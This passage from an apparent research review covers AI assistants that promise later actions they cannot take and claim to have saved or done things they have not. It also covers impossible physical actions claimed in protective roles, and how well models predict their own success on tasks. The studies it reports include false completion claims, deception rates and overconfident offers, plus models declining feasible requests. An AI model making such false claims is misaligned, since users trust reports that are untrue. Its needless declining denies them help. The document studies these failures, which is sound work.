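| The same and a scheduler | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| The same and a memory | 28.8 | 16.8 |
| The same and a human team | 23.7 | 16.7 |

Giving an assistant a new tool mostly removes the failures the tool was built to prevent. Among general assistants without tools, 54.8% of promises were temporal failures. With a scheduler, that share fell to 0.2%, but about a third of promises were still empty because the models kept promising to send emails or remember things.

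The support role reduced failures in most setups, but models that speak for a company also tend to make promises on behalf of its staff. Without tools, 27.3% of the support agents' promises were that somebody else would act, compared with 1.3% for the general assistants.

In the second row of the table, adding three irrelevant tools, including a calculator, cut Llama's failure rate from 50.2% to 19.5%. Gemma's rose from 38.2% to 47.4%, and its false completion claims roughly doubled. This is odd, because these tools can't send reminders. Merely having a tool list seems to affect what a model promises, though the direction varies by model.

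The type of request mattered even more than the tools. Across both roles, models without tools failed on 82% of requests to remember something, 47% of requests to deliver something later, 28% of reminders, 24% of callbacks and 19% of requests to watch for an event. Tang and colleagues point out that "I'll remember" is the natural way to agree to a request to remember. When asked for a reminder, the models more often explained how to set a phone alarm.

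The headline failure rate of 45.9% depends heavily on the mix of requests. Tang and colleagues looked for real examples in two large collections of chatbot conversations, but none passed their review. They wrote 153 of the 293 requests from templates, including almost all of those about memory and later delivery. On the 114 requests adapted from commands to voice assistants, the failure rate was 26.2%. If an operator's users rarely ask the assistant to remember anything, the failure rate should be closer to 26.2% than to 45.9%.

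Missing information explains many of these failures, but not all. Adding the paragraph about their situation, the simplest of the study's three remedies, lowered the failure rate of general assistants without tools from 45.9% to 25.0%. Even with that paragraph, which includes the sentence "You cannot act between messages", the assistants made a promise they couldn't keep or claimed to have done something they hadn't in a quarter of replies.

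### Promises that a tool could have kept

A model with a scheduler can set a reminder only if it calls the scheduler. The four models, acting as general assistants, called it in 54.8% of replies. Of the feasible promises that needed a call, 16.4% didn't get one, but more than half of those came in replies such as "What time tomorrow would you like me to remind you?", where the model was reasonably waiting for an answer. Excluding those replies, the share of promises without the needed call was 7.6%, compared with 8.6% for models with a memory and 2.3% for those that could pass cases to a human team.

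With the scheduler, Gemma made no unanchored promises, while nearly one in ten of Llama's and Ministral's promises were unanchored. The true failure rates may be slightly higher, because the benchmark checks only that the model called a suitable tool. A reminder set for the wrong day still counts as a success.

The memory setup produced the most false completion claims. Llama saved the fact or preference in 62.8% of its replies there and falsely claimed to have done something in only 2.0%. The other three models called the memory tool in under 20% of replies, and in 10.9% to 15.7% they reported that something "has been saved" without saving it.

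Llama made many empty promises when it had no tools, but it was also the most likely to use tools when it had them. With a scheduler, it declined only 0.5% of the requests it could have fulfilled. Qwen, which made the fewest empty promises without tools, declined 15.0%. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from a general tendency to accept or decline requests, largely regardless of what they can do in a given deployment. A developer who picked the model with the fewest empty promises could get one that declines reminders it could have set.

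### A frontier model that mostly declines

Tang and colleagues ran the same benchmark on GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI. With no tools and no information about its situation, it failed in 4.4% of replies and honestly deferred in 81.6%. It made no false completion claims in 5,860 replies across all conditions. When it had a scheduler, it often asked for details before acting, and 1.2% of its feasible promises lacked the necessary call (95% interval, 0 to 4.0%).

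GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge for the whole study, so it graded its own replies. The human annotators labelled only replies from the four open models, so their labels can't show whether it undercounted its own failures. It also ran with some reasoning and at a different sampling temperature, while the open models ran without reasoning. Still, it would have had to miss about nine in ten of its own failures for its true failure rate to match that of the open models. The 4.4% figure is uncertain, but the improvement is probably real.

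### How often it happens in ordinary conversations

Every request in the benchmark invites a promise, unlike most messages to a chatbot. To estimate how common empty commitments were in normal use, Tang and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Those assistants had no tools, so they could not have kept any promise to act later.

The researchers sampled about 50,000 replies. They used an automatic detector and judge to check every reply with wording such as "I'll" or "remind you", and a random subset of the rest. They found 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000 replies.

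A human check cut that estimate to about 0.39 per 1,000 replies. Of 49 replies in which the detector had found an empty commitment, only seven (14.3%) contained one. Most of the others were promises inside text that the user had asked for, such as a line in a story or an email, or descriptions of what the assistant was about to do in the same reply. Because the check covered so few replies, the share of correct detections could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 27%, or roughly 0.2 to 0.7 empty commitments per 1,000 replies. The detector may also have missed some empty commitments.

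Unlike the benchmark, this sample isn't limited to requests for later action, so it would also include promises nobody asked for. It still excludes offers. It is also old, and people now use assistants for many more tasks that continue after the conversation.

OpenAI has published a more recent figure, but it covers too many kinds of deception to settle the question. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) counts false claims of working in the background as deception, along with made-up citations, false reports of what tools returned and several other kinds. Automatic monitors that read the models' private reasoning flagged deception of any kind in 7.7% of production traffic for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The card doesn't break down these totals, so the drop could have come entirely from other kinds of deception. OpenAI checked representative conversations for deception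 again for the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), mainly to catch any large increase, and concluded that one was unlikely.

### Assistants in protective roles

False promises are more dangerous when an assistant tells an injured person that help is on the way. In *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, Lee (2026) gave eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5, the role of an assistant at a water park, a bar, a restaurant and similar places. The models had no tools and were not told what the role allowed them to do. In some sessions one person described an incident and asked for help, while in others the people involved argued with each other in front of the assistant. Each of the 17 scenarios ran 100 times per model, for a total of 13,600 sessions.

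In many replies, models claimed actions that a text program cannot perform. In a bar scenario, a model said that security staff would keep the other person from leaving until the police came, or that it would do so itself if they were busy. In another scenario, a model playing a flight attendant's assistant said it would "gently fan your arm with my hand" to cool a burn.

Lee counted any reply in which the model presented itself as able to take a real-world action it couldn't take. The question "do you want me to call the staff?" counted because the model had no way to call anyone, but advice to tell a member of staff didn't. Lee therefore included offers, which Tang and colleagues set aside, but didn't report them separately from promises and claims to have acted.

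The table averages Lee's rates over the eight models, in per cent.

| Scenario | One person speaks | Several people speak |
|---|---|---|
| Water park, unwanted touching and a fight | 26 | 87 |
| Water park, dispute over a place by the pool | 82 | 87 |
| Bar, injury from a bottle | 30 | 95 |
| Restaurant, dispute over a table | 13 | 87 |
| Park, dog injury | 16 | 70 |
| Library, dispute over a book | 12 | 52 |
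| Aircraft, coffee burn | 28 | 33 |
| Conflict between partners | 0 | 9 and 6 |

The averages don't show how much the models differed. In the aircraft scenario with a human crew member present, Claude and GPT-5.6 made no such claims, and Gemini usually didn't either. They gave first-aid advice and left the physical care to the crew member. Grok's rate rose from 0% when the passenger spoke alone to 100% when the crew member joined in, and it narrated care such as applying a cold compress. Lee suspects that Grok was treating the scene as role-play, which would be a different problem from misjudging what it can do.

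According to Lee, a model infers its abilities from its role. A human assistant at a water park could call security, so a model in that role writes as if it could too. Training has also made the model generally inclined to help people in distress, and its instructions don't specify the limits of what it can do.

False claims were rare in the two scenarios about conflict between partners, even though one involved a knife and a head injury. None of the eight models made any when one partner told the story alone. When both partners spoke, most rates were close to zero, but Gemini reached 40% in the knife scenario and Gemma 40% in the other. Lee argues that safety training has taught models to respond to domestic violence by referring people to those who can help, so they don't need to invent an action. The models did give a crisis hotline in 76% to 100% of sessions where one partner spoke alone.

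Hotline referrals explain the difference in false claims less well when both partners spoke. In the knife scenario, GPT-5.6, Grok, Llama, Qwen and Mistral never mentioned a hotline, yet they made false claims in at most 6% of sessions. Advice to seek medical attention can't explain the difference either, because almost all replies in the study gave it where it was needed. The setting might explain it, since an assistant could plausibly summon staff in a bar but usually not in a quarrel between partners. If so, the models made fewer false claims because the situation suggested fewer actions they could take, and safety training had little to do with it.

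Lee did not test whether stating the limits of the role stops the claims. Tang and colleagues ran a similar test in their benchmark, with different models and milder situations, and plainly stating the limits removed a little under half of the failures. Their results are also some evidence against the idea that an institutional role makes failures more likely, since support agents failed less often than general assistants in most setups.

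Each of Lee's scenarios used a single wording, so a rate of 100% means the model nearly always responds that way to one particular prompt. Other descriptions of the same incident could give quite different results. The sessions with several speakers also included special formatting instructions, so the increase may not be due to the extra speakers alone.

Even so, Lee's study is a reason not to read too much into GPT-6.1 Sol's 4.4%. When one person described the poolside dispute, GPT-5.6 claimed or offered an impossible action in 95% of sessions. The models and situations differ, but Lee also counts replies that Tang and colleagues exclude, such as "I can help contact venue management". A model could learn to stop saying "I'll remind you tomorrow" and still make offers of that kind.

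### Offers that depend on a missing tool

An assistant with some tools may offer to do things that require tools it lacks. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) labels this error "Missing Tool". The label covers any reply that refers to an action or ability that no available tool can provide, such as an offer to book a table when the assistant can only look up restaurants.

To see how often it occurs naturally, they took 2,500 conversations in which an assistant had just received a result from a tool, and had four small open models write the reply to the user. Automatic judges found errors in 2,155 of the 9,163 usable replies. A missing tool was the main error in 23.3% of those, which is about 500 replies, or one in 18 of all usable replies. Nobody had specifically asked for an extra service, so this comes closer to measuring volunteered offers than the benchmark of Tang and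 colleagues does. But the category also includes claims to have already acted, so the rate for offers alone could be well below one in 18. It could also be higher, because the judges recorded only one main error per reply.

Most of the dataset consists of errors that Ivanov and colleagues created on purpose, so its wording isn't good evidence of how assistants talk. In 99% of the artificial missing-tool examples, the reply ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like", which would have let a detector spot the error without looking at the tools. The researchers reworded those sentences and added similar offers to correct replies, along with the tools needed to carry them out. A detector trained on the result has to compare the offer with the tool list, as an assistant would have to do before making an offer.

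*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) describes a stricter test. The user asks for a particular tool, but the only one available can't do the job. A reply fails if it says that the requested tool exists, tries to call it or invents a substitute. It also fails if it answers the question directly, because the answer was supposed to come from the tool. A user who only wanted the answer might be happy with such a reply, so a high failure rate wouldn't necessarily mean that many users were let down.

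A tool on the list can also fail after the user has accepted an offer. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) separates failures that a tool reports, such as a timeout, from those where it signals success but returns empty or corrupted data. That distinction accounts for almost all the variation in the study's results. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Thinking questions that required a web search and made every search return an error, the model still had a deception rate of 9.1%, even though the failures were reported. An assistant with a working search tool can reasonably offer to look up a train time, but if the search fails, it has to say so instead of making up a time.

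## When asked beforehand, can a model predict whether it will succeed?

A developer can check an assistant's tools to see whether it can set a reminder it offers, but the tools don't show whether it can fix a particular bug or recall a particular fact. For those tasks, the assistant needs to estimate its own chances of success. Researchers usually get this estimate by asking for it, so nearly all the results below measure the confidence models report when asked. A model that gives a sensible estimate when asked might still not use it before offering to help.

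In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to estimate, before it answered a question, the probability that it knew the answer, which they called P(IK), for "I know". *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to P(IS), for "I succeed". Many of the things assistants offer to do are more like fixing a bug than recalling the capital of France. Fixing a bug takes a series of edits, commands and tests, any of which can go wrong.

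### Confidence on short coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python problems in one attempt. They told the model not to solve the problem yet and warned that failing it later would be a very costly mistake. The model then tried to solve the problem in a separate conversation.

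The researchers turned off private reasoning because a model that can reason might solve the problem and report how it went instead of predicting whether it would succeed. The results therefore describe these models in a mode that many products don't use.

Every model's predicted success rate was higher than its actual success rate. Most models' predictions were still better than chance at separating the problems they would solve from those they would fail. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and AUROC, which measures this ability to separate the two, tended to improve. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. The Claude models' AUROC started low, however, and for most of them it was still lower than for several Llama and GPT models.

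The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. If the pattern holds for later models, switching to a stronger one will reduce failed offers because it can do more tasks, but it may not be better at recognising the tasks it still can't do.

### Earning more by accepting fewer contracts

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 for a correct solution to a Python problem and deducted $1 for a wrong one. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Earlier contracts stayed in the conversation, along with the results of those the model had accepted.

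Half the contracts were solvable, so a model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would break even on average. For the contracts, the researchers collected 271 problems that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They then ran all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts. They tested GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, on a slightly modified set.

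GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. But Sonnet 3.5 did not get better at telling the contracts apart, as measured by AUROC.

A model can increase its profit without ranking the contracts any better. Let *a* be the share of solvable contracts it accepts and *b* the share of unsolvable ones. Since half the contracts are of each kind, its expected profit per contract is (*a* − *b*)/2 dollars. Suppose an overconfident model accepts 98% of the solvable contracts and 94% of the unsolvable ones. It earns 2 cents per contract. If it then accepts only contracts it is more confident about, it might take 70% of the solvable ones and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and earn 20 cents. It can rank the contracts in the same order both times, so its AUROC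 need not change. At first its confidence estimates were so high that it accepted nearly every contract, so the ranking had almost no effect on its choices.

Despite the gain, this imaginary model now turns down 30% of the work it could have done, which in an assistant would mean missed offers. A stricter threshold also can't help a model that has no ability to distinguish the contracts it can complete from those it can't.

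Sonnet 3.5's stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate, which Barkan and colleagues attribute to risk aversion. They found that each model's decisions closely followed a rule of accepting a contract when its stated confidence exceeded some threshold, which could depend on its winnings so far. The thresholds were higher than 50%, the level that someone who cared only about average profit would use.

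The threshold reflects how heavily a model weighs losses against gains. At the threshold *p*, accepting and declining have equal expected value to the model, so *p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*), where *w* is the money earned so far and *u*(*w*) is its value to the model. For a model with no winnings and a threshold of 80%, setting *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1 gives *u*(−1) = −4, so losing a dollar counts four times as much as winning one. If many of the model's estimates lie just above 80%, a small drop in confidence will make it decline many contracts.

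Some of this caution may come from the instructions, which told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence. A model that followed these instructions would look risk-averse regardless of how it valued money.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 increased their profits most. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets, although it is larger. Even after eight contracts, every model predicted an average success rate above 50%. The models' choices were reasonable given their estimates, but the estimates were too high, so the choices were not the best possible. These results suggest that feedback on failed offers could reduce an assistant's bad offers, at least within one conversation, but assistants seldom get such clear feedback in ordinary use.

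### Confidence before and during long tasks

In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after every call it estimated its chance of solving the task. The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with the task.

Most models' estimates of whether they would succeed did not improve as they worked. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less so. In four of the ten models, the final estimate, made after submitting the work, had a significantly higher AUROC than the first. The Sonnet models initially got better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, because their confidence rose quickly on the former. Their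 confidence then rose gradually on the tasks they would fail as well, and by the later steps their AUROC had dropped below its starting value. Reasoning models, which could think privately in this test, did no better than the others.

Kaddour and colleagues tested three models from late 2025 on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A separate copy of each model made the estimates. Before the work began, this copy could read the code but not change or run it. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished fix, with either a neutral prompt or instructions to look for bugs.

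| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average prediction after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average prediction after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

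The paper's best-known result, that some agents predicted 77% success and achieved 22%, comes from Gemini's review of finished work. Gemini's predictions before starting, which matter more for offers, were worse. They averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank one task above another.

All three models were slightly better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail before the work than in the neutral review. With only 100 tasks, chance could explain each difference. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer. For one task in a web browser, the advance estimate was 45% because the model wasn't sure it could find the exact name of a setting. After seeing the fix, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the fix failed.

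In this study, confidence fell as the work went on, whereas the Sonnet models' confidence had risen in the earlier one. This might be because the tasks were harder, or because a separate copy of the model judged the progress instead of the agent doing the work. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The drop was of little use for predicting success, since it was slightly larger on the tasks that Claude went on to solve.

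A developer can correct a model's average confidence without retraining it. For GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews, a standard statistical adjustment cut the average gap between stated confidence and observed success from 42 percentage points to one. Such an adjustment would stop the model from rating a one-in-three chance as a near certainty. But it keeps the tasks ranked in the same order of confidence, so the model would remain about as bad at predicting which tasks it will solve.

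More recent models show a similar weakness early in long research tasks. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, including Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5, on difficult questions that required web research. The models gave a confidence score at every step. At the end of a run, these scores separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. The average was only 0.60 halfway through, and still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete.

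Li and colleagues attribute this to models changing direction as they search. On BrowseComp, one of their three question sets, the models abandoned a line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. Confidence was almost unrelated to success before the last change of direction, when the model was still pursuing a search it would abandon. The relationship strengthened over the next few steps.

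The models may judge finished research better than finished code because they can check an answer against the clues in the question, whereas a code fix can look right and still fail tests that the reviewer can't see. But an assistant has to make its offer before it has an answer or a fix to check.

### Letting models set their own limits

In all these experiments the researchers chose the tasks, whereas an assistant that makes an offer chooses its own. Two studies come closer to that situation by asking models to propose tasks they think they can or can't do.

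In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write 450 tasks they considered feasible and 450 they considered infeasible. The researchers later gave each model 400 tasks of each kind, which it could answer or declare infeasible. The two judgments agreed at most 80% of the time, a rate GPT-4o reached with an elaborate prompt and Mistral Large with a plain one.

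Kale and Nadadur's test cannot show that models misjudge their abilities at least 20% of the time, as they conclude, because it doesn't measure whether the answers are correct. A model that confidently attempted every task it had called feasible and got them all wrong would look perfectly consistent on those tasks. The test also counts it as a disagreement when a model calls a task infeasible both times but gives a different reason.

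When their judgments disagreed on tasks near the limits of their expertise or computing ability, all five models tended to call a task feasible when they proposed it and infeasible when they had to do it. These reversals weren't always common, and GPT-4o was consistent on 88% of such tasks. Still, a model with this tendency would make offers and then back out once the user accepted.

In *Mirage of Mastery* (2026), Kale asked four models to give problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that they were sure they could solve, and then to confirm their choices. Software altered the problems by replacing technical terms, translating the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and changing the numbers by about 15%. Experts removed altered versions that had become harder. The models called between 46% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 79% (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3) of the remaining versions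 infeasible.

Kale argues that the models had memorised solutions and mistaken this for the ability to solve such problems. That may be partly right, but the odd mixture of languages and terms could also have affected the models' answers. And because Kale kept only problems that the model had approved twice, the approval rate would probably have fallen somewhat on any third assessment. The study does show that a model's assessment of its own limits can depend heavily on wording. *KnowRL* (2025) uses tasks that models propose in this way as training material.

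*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested self-prediction more broadly. In one of its three tests, a model received four exam questions with their answers and ranked the questions by how difficult it would find them. Larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and smaller models about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Reasoning models averaged 68.3%, about the same as comparable models without reasoning (68.7%).

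This ranking is a poor measure of whether a model can foresee failure. It counted questions the model got wrong as harder than those it got right, and if two questions had the same result, it counted the one that took a longer answer as harder. The reasoning models got 88% of the questions right. If their errors were independent, nearly four in five pairs of questions would have been ranked by answer length alone.

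The models also predicted whether they would answer or refuse about 1,000 requests, some for dangerous information. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting a refusal and then answering. So a model that overstates its ability on one kind of request can understate what it will do on another.

### Self-knowledge or a shared sense of difficulty?

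A model could beat chance in most of these experiments without any information about its own abilities, if it had learned from its training text which tasks are generally hard. That would have been enough for a perfect score in the contract experiment, because every model had solved all of the solvable problems and failed all of the unsolvable ones.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a test to separate the two explanations. If a model has special access to its own state, it should predict its own behavior better than another model can from the same information. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) applies this test to success on exam questions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which questions each of them would get right. Neither model predicted its own success better than the other model did, even when they saw only the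 question. When they also saw the answer, Qwen predicted Llama's success better than Llama did.

Pareto AI's undated post *LLM Metacognition* gives the most detailed evidence that models share a sense of which questions are difficult. The researchers started with 19 models and asked each whether it could correctly answer questions about Wikipedia passages, with the passages removed. Models that said yes more often were not significantly more accurate.

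The researchers then assumed that each model ranks questions on a hidden scale of difficulty and answers yes to everything below a cut-off. From the models' answers, they estimated how similar these scales were. A single common scale accounted for 55% of the variation, and the researchers argue that most of the rest was a statistical artefact. On this account, cautious and bold models rank questions in much the same order of difficulty but have different cut-offs.

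To test this, the researchers shifted the internal state of another model, Mistral-7B, along one direction, which made it say yes more or less often. By adjusting only the size of the shift, they could match each of the 19 models' answers about 80% of the time. This is not necessarily strong evidence, because a model that always said yes would also agree 80% of the time with one that says yes to 80% of questions.

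Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, extended the work to 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to six benchmarks covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific code. They examined cases where one model predicted it could answer and another predicted it couldn't. If these predictions reflected each model's own strengths, the model that predicted success should do better. The relationship between prediction and performance was very weak, with an average correlation of 0.037 on the Wikipedia questions, and it disappeared among models of similar overall accuracy.

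Mathematics seemed to be an exception because reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a problem, often solved it first and then reported the result. Barkan and colleagues had turned reasoning off to prevent this. An assistant could privately try a short task, such as a calculation, before offering to do it, but for a task that takes an hour, it would have to do most of the work before it knew whether to offer.

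Moran and Whiting also compared a model's own judgment with the average judgment of all the models. GPT-4o's own judgments over 20 repetitions predicted its success on mathematics with an AUROC of 0.63, while the group average reached 0.74. The group average did better in every comparison except one near tie. A developer might therefore learn more about which tasks an assistant will fail by asking several models than by asking the assistant repeatedly.

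The models' writing contained some information useful for predicting success. A simple classifier that used features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as the words "maybe" or "stuck", beat the model's own yes or no on three of the six benchmarks. On the legal questions it scored 0.79, compared with 0.47 for the model. But the models were asked only for a yes or no, and a percentage might have conveyed more of this information.

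Models' choices seem to give stronger evidence that they know their limits. In the Delegate Game, from the undated interim report *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate. A model that knows its limits should pass the teammate the questions it got wrong in an earlier test. Most models did so more often than chance, but the correlation between passing and earlier errors never exceeded 0.32, where 1 would be perfect. *Search2Skill* (2026) found a similar pattern in four Qwen3 models, which chose to search for outside help 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they went on to get wrong.

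These choices could also come from a sense of how hard the question is. The Delegate Game researchers controlled for some surface clues, such as question length, and some models' choices were still linked to their earlier success. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) adds a stricter control, the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. But what is hard for people may be easy for language models. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models' estimates of how hard questions were for students barely tracked whether the models themselves answered correctly, with AUROC mostly between 0.50 and 0.60. So even after controlling for human difficulty, the choices could still come from a sense of what is hard for language models in general, which is the shared signal that Moran and Whiting found.

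Studies disagree on whether models can predict their own behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanations help predict its behaviour better than another model's explanations do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage in two 8-billion-parameter models trained to predict themselves and each other. A model that can predict its behaviour might still be unable to predict whether it will succeed, for example whether its code will work.

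### Reading expected success from internal activations

A model might contain information about its chances of success that doesn't appear in its output. As it reads a question, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on these numbers to predict, before the model starts writing, whether its answer will be correct.

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built such a probe for six open models. They recorded the activations at the last word of each trivia question, then let the model answer. They averaged the activations for the questions it got right (μ_true) and for those it got wrong (μ_false). The difference *w* = μ_true − μ_false points from expected failure towards expected success. A new question with activations *h* gets the score (*h* − μ) · *w* / ‖*w*‖, where μ is the midpoint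 between the two averages. A higher score means the question's activations are more like those for questions the model got right.

For two of the models, the table compares the AUROC of this score with that of the model's stated confidence. The researchers trained every probe on the trivia questions alone.

| Test questions | Llama 3.3 70B, stated | Llama 3.3 70B, probe | Qwen 2.5 7B, stated | Qwen 2.5 7B, probe |
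|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Countries of cities | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The probe did better than asking the model on factual questions, but on word problems it was close to chance for Llama and only a little better for Qwen. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of question did reasonably well on every dataset, so the activations do contain some information about success on word problems. The pattern differs from the one for trivia, though, so a developer couldn't trust a probe trained on trivia to judge an offer of a long calculation.

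Again, the probe might be measuring how hard the question is rather than anything about the model. On trivia, a predictor given only the question's text beat the probe for five of the six models. The probe was usually better on new kinds of factual question, which suggests that it had learned more than patterns in how trivia questions are written.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by predicting a model's success from another model's activations. On ordinary question sets, the other model's activations usually predicted success about as well as the model's own. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe could predict one model's success largely by predicting the other's.

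The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. This small advantage is the clearest sign in these studies that a model's activations contain private information about its chances of success. The difference between the two subjects fits the idea that a model can partly detect whether it has a fact in memory, while success at mathematics depends on steps it hasn't taken yet. Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, but one with 32 billion showed the same overall pattern.

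Probes can also predict failure soon after an agent starts work. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), probes on two small Qwen models playing a crafting game reached 0.86 and 0.81 after one round. In a simulated web shop, the probe for one of these models scored only 0.59 after the first round but 0.90 after the third. An assistant making an offer hasn't started the task, so there are no rounds to probe. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) comes closer to this situation because it trains some of its probes to predict a model's expected success rate before the model writes anything.

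### When a sense of difficulty is enough

For choosing which tasks to offer, it may not matter much whether a model's confidence comes from self-knowledge or from a good sense of difficulty. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two bugs in Django, a web framework. An agent fixed the first bug in nine of ten attempts and the second in one of ten. A predictor that uses only these two success rates has an AUROC of 0.9 over all 20 attempts, but it does no better than chance among the attempts at either bug alone, because it gives them all the same score.

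Such a predictor is enough for an assistant that hasn't started yet, because it shows that the assistant should offer to fix the first bug and not the second. It is useless for deciding whether to stop an attempt that is going badly. Even a perfect estimate of ability may not reach an AUROC of 1, because success can depend partly on chance. In this example, the highest AUROC any advance estimate could reach is 0.9.

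Models seem to make poor use of the information they have about a task's difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor by Ge and colleagues that scored 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified using only the problem descriptions. The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested scored 0.53 to 0.64 when asked beforehand, although they could also read the code. The comparison is rough because these models were tested on a different, harder collection of tasks.

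A model's sense of how difficult a task is helps least when the model fails because the deployment lacks something the task needs. Thinking of a word for Hangman and setting a reminder are easy for people, so a model that judged them by general difficulty would be confident about both, even in a product with no hidden memory or scheduler. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a test for this, which takes tasks that agents have completed and removes the tools that every successful attempt used. A model that went only by how hard the task sounds would give the same estimate with or without those tools.

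## How can self-knowledge be measured at the moment of the offer?

In most experiments that measure a model's confidence before it attempts a task, a researcher picks the task and asks the model how likely it is to succeed. An assistant that ends a reply with "Want me to turn this into a spreadsheet?" has picked the task itself, and nobody has asked it to estimate its chances. To find out whether assistants can do what they offer, researchers have to collect such offers, accept them and check the results. No published study seems to do this with offers from ordinary chats, though a few come close.

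### Confidence on request and what a model does

Asking a model about its confidence gives it a reason to consider how hard the task is, but it may make an offer without considering this, simply as a friendly way to end a reply. The wording of the question can also change the answer a great deal. In an amateur's informal test, Claude Opus 4.5 estimated its chance of multiplying two nine-digit numbers without tools at 0.1% when asked only for its confidence, and at 15% to 25% when also told to do the multiplication.

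This is weak evidence. The experimenter ran each condition four times on the public chat website, threw out one run as an outlier and averaged the other three. The second prompt told Claude to "prove it", which may have worked as encouragement. The experimenter's baseline test even suggests the opposite, since its prompt also asked for a confidence estimate followed by a solution, yet Claude put its confidence below 0.5% on every problem with numbers of eight or more digits. At most, the experiment shows that Claude's stated confidence can change a lot, but it doesn't show which figure, if any, Claude relies on when it makes an offer.

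The baseline shows why the estimate and the attempt need the same instructions. Claude gave up on the long problems, so its low estimates were accurate about what it would do. When the experimenter insisted that it attempt every problem and check each answer by a second method, it solved all 12, up to 14 digits by 14 digits, but still estimated its chances on the hardest ones at below 1%.

More careful experiments suggest that models often fail to act on the confidence they state. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on exam questions they could answer or skip. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and skipping earned nothing. A model with confidence *c* in its answer should therefore answer only if *c* is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% when λ is 10. The models still answered almost every question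 as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100 points. On the hardest of the three exams, GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 67%, but with penalties of 10 points or more its choices matched the rule only 26% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

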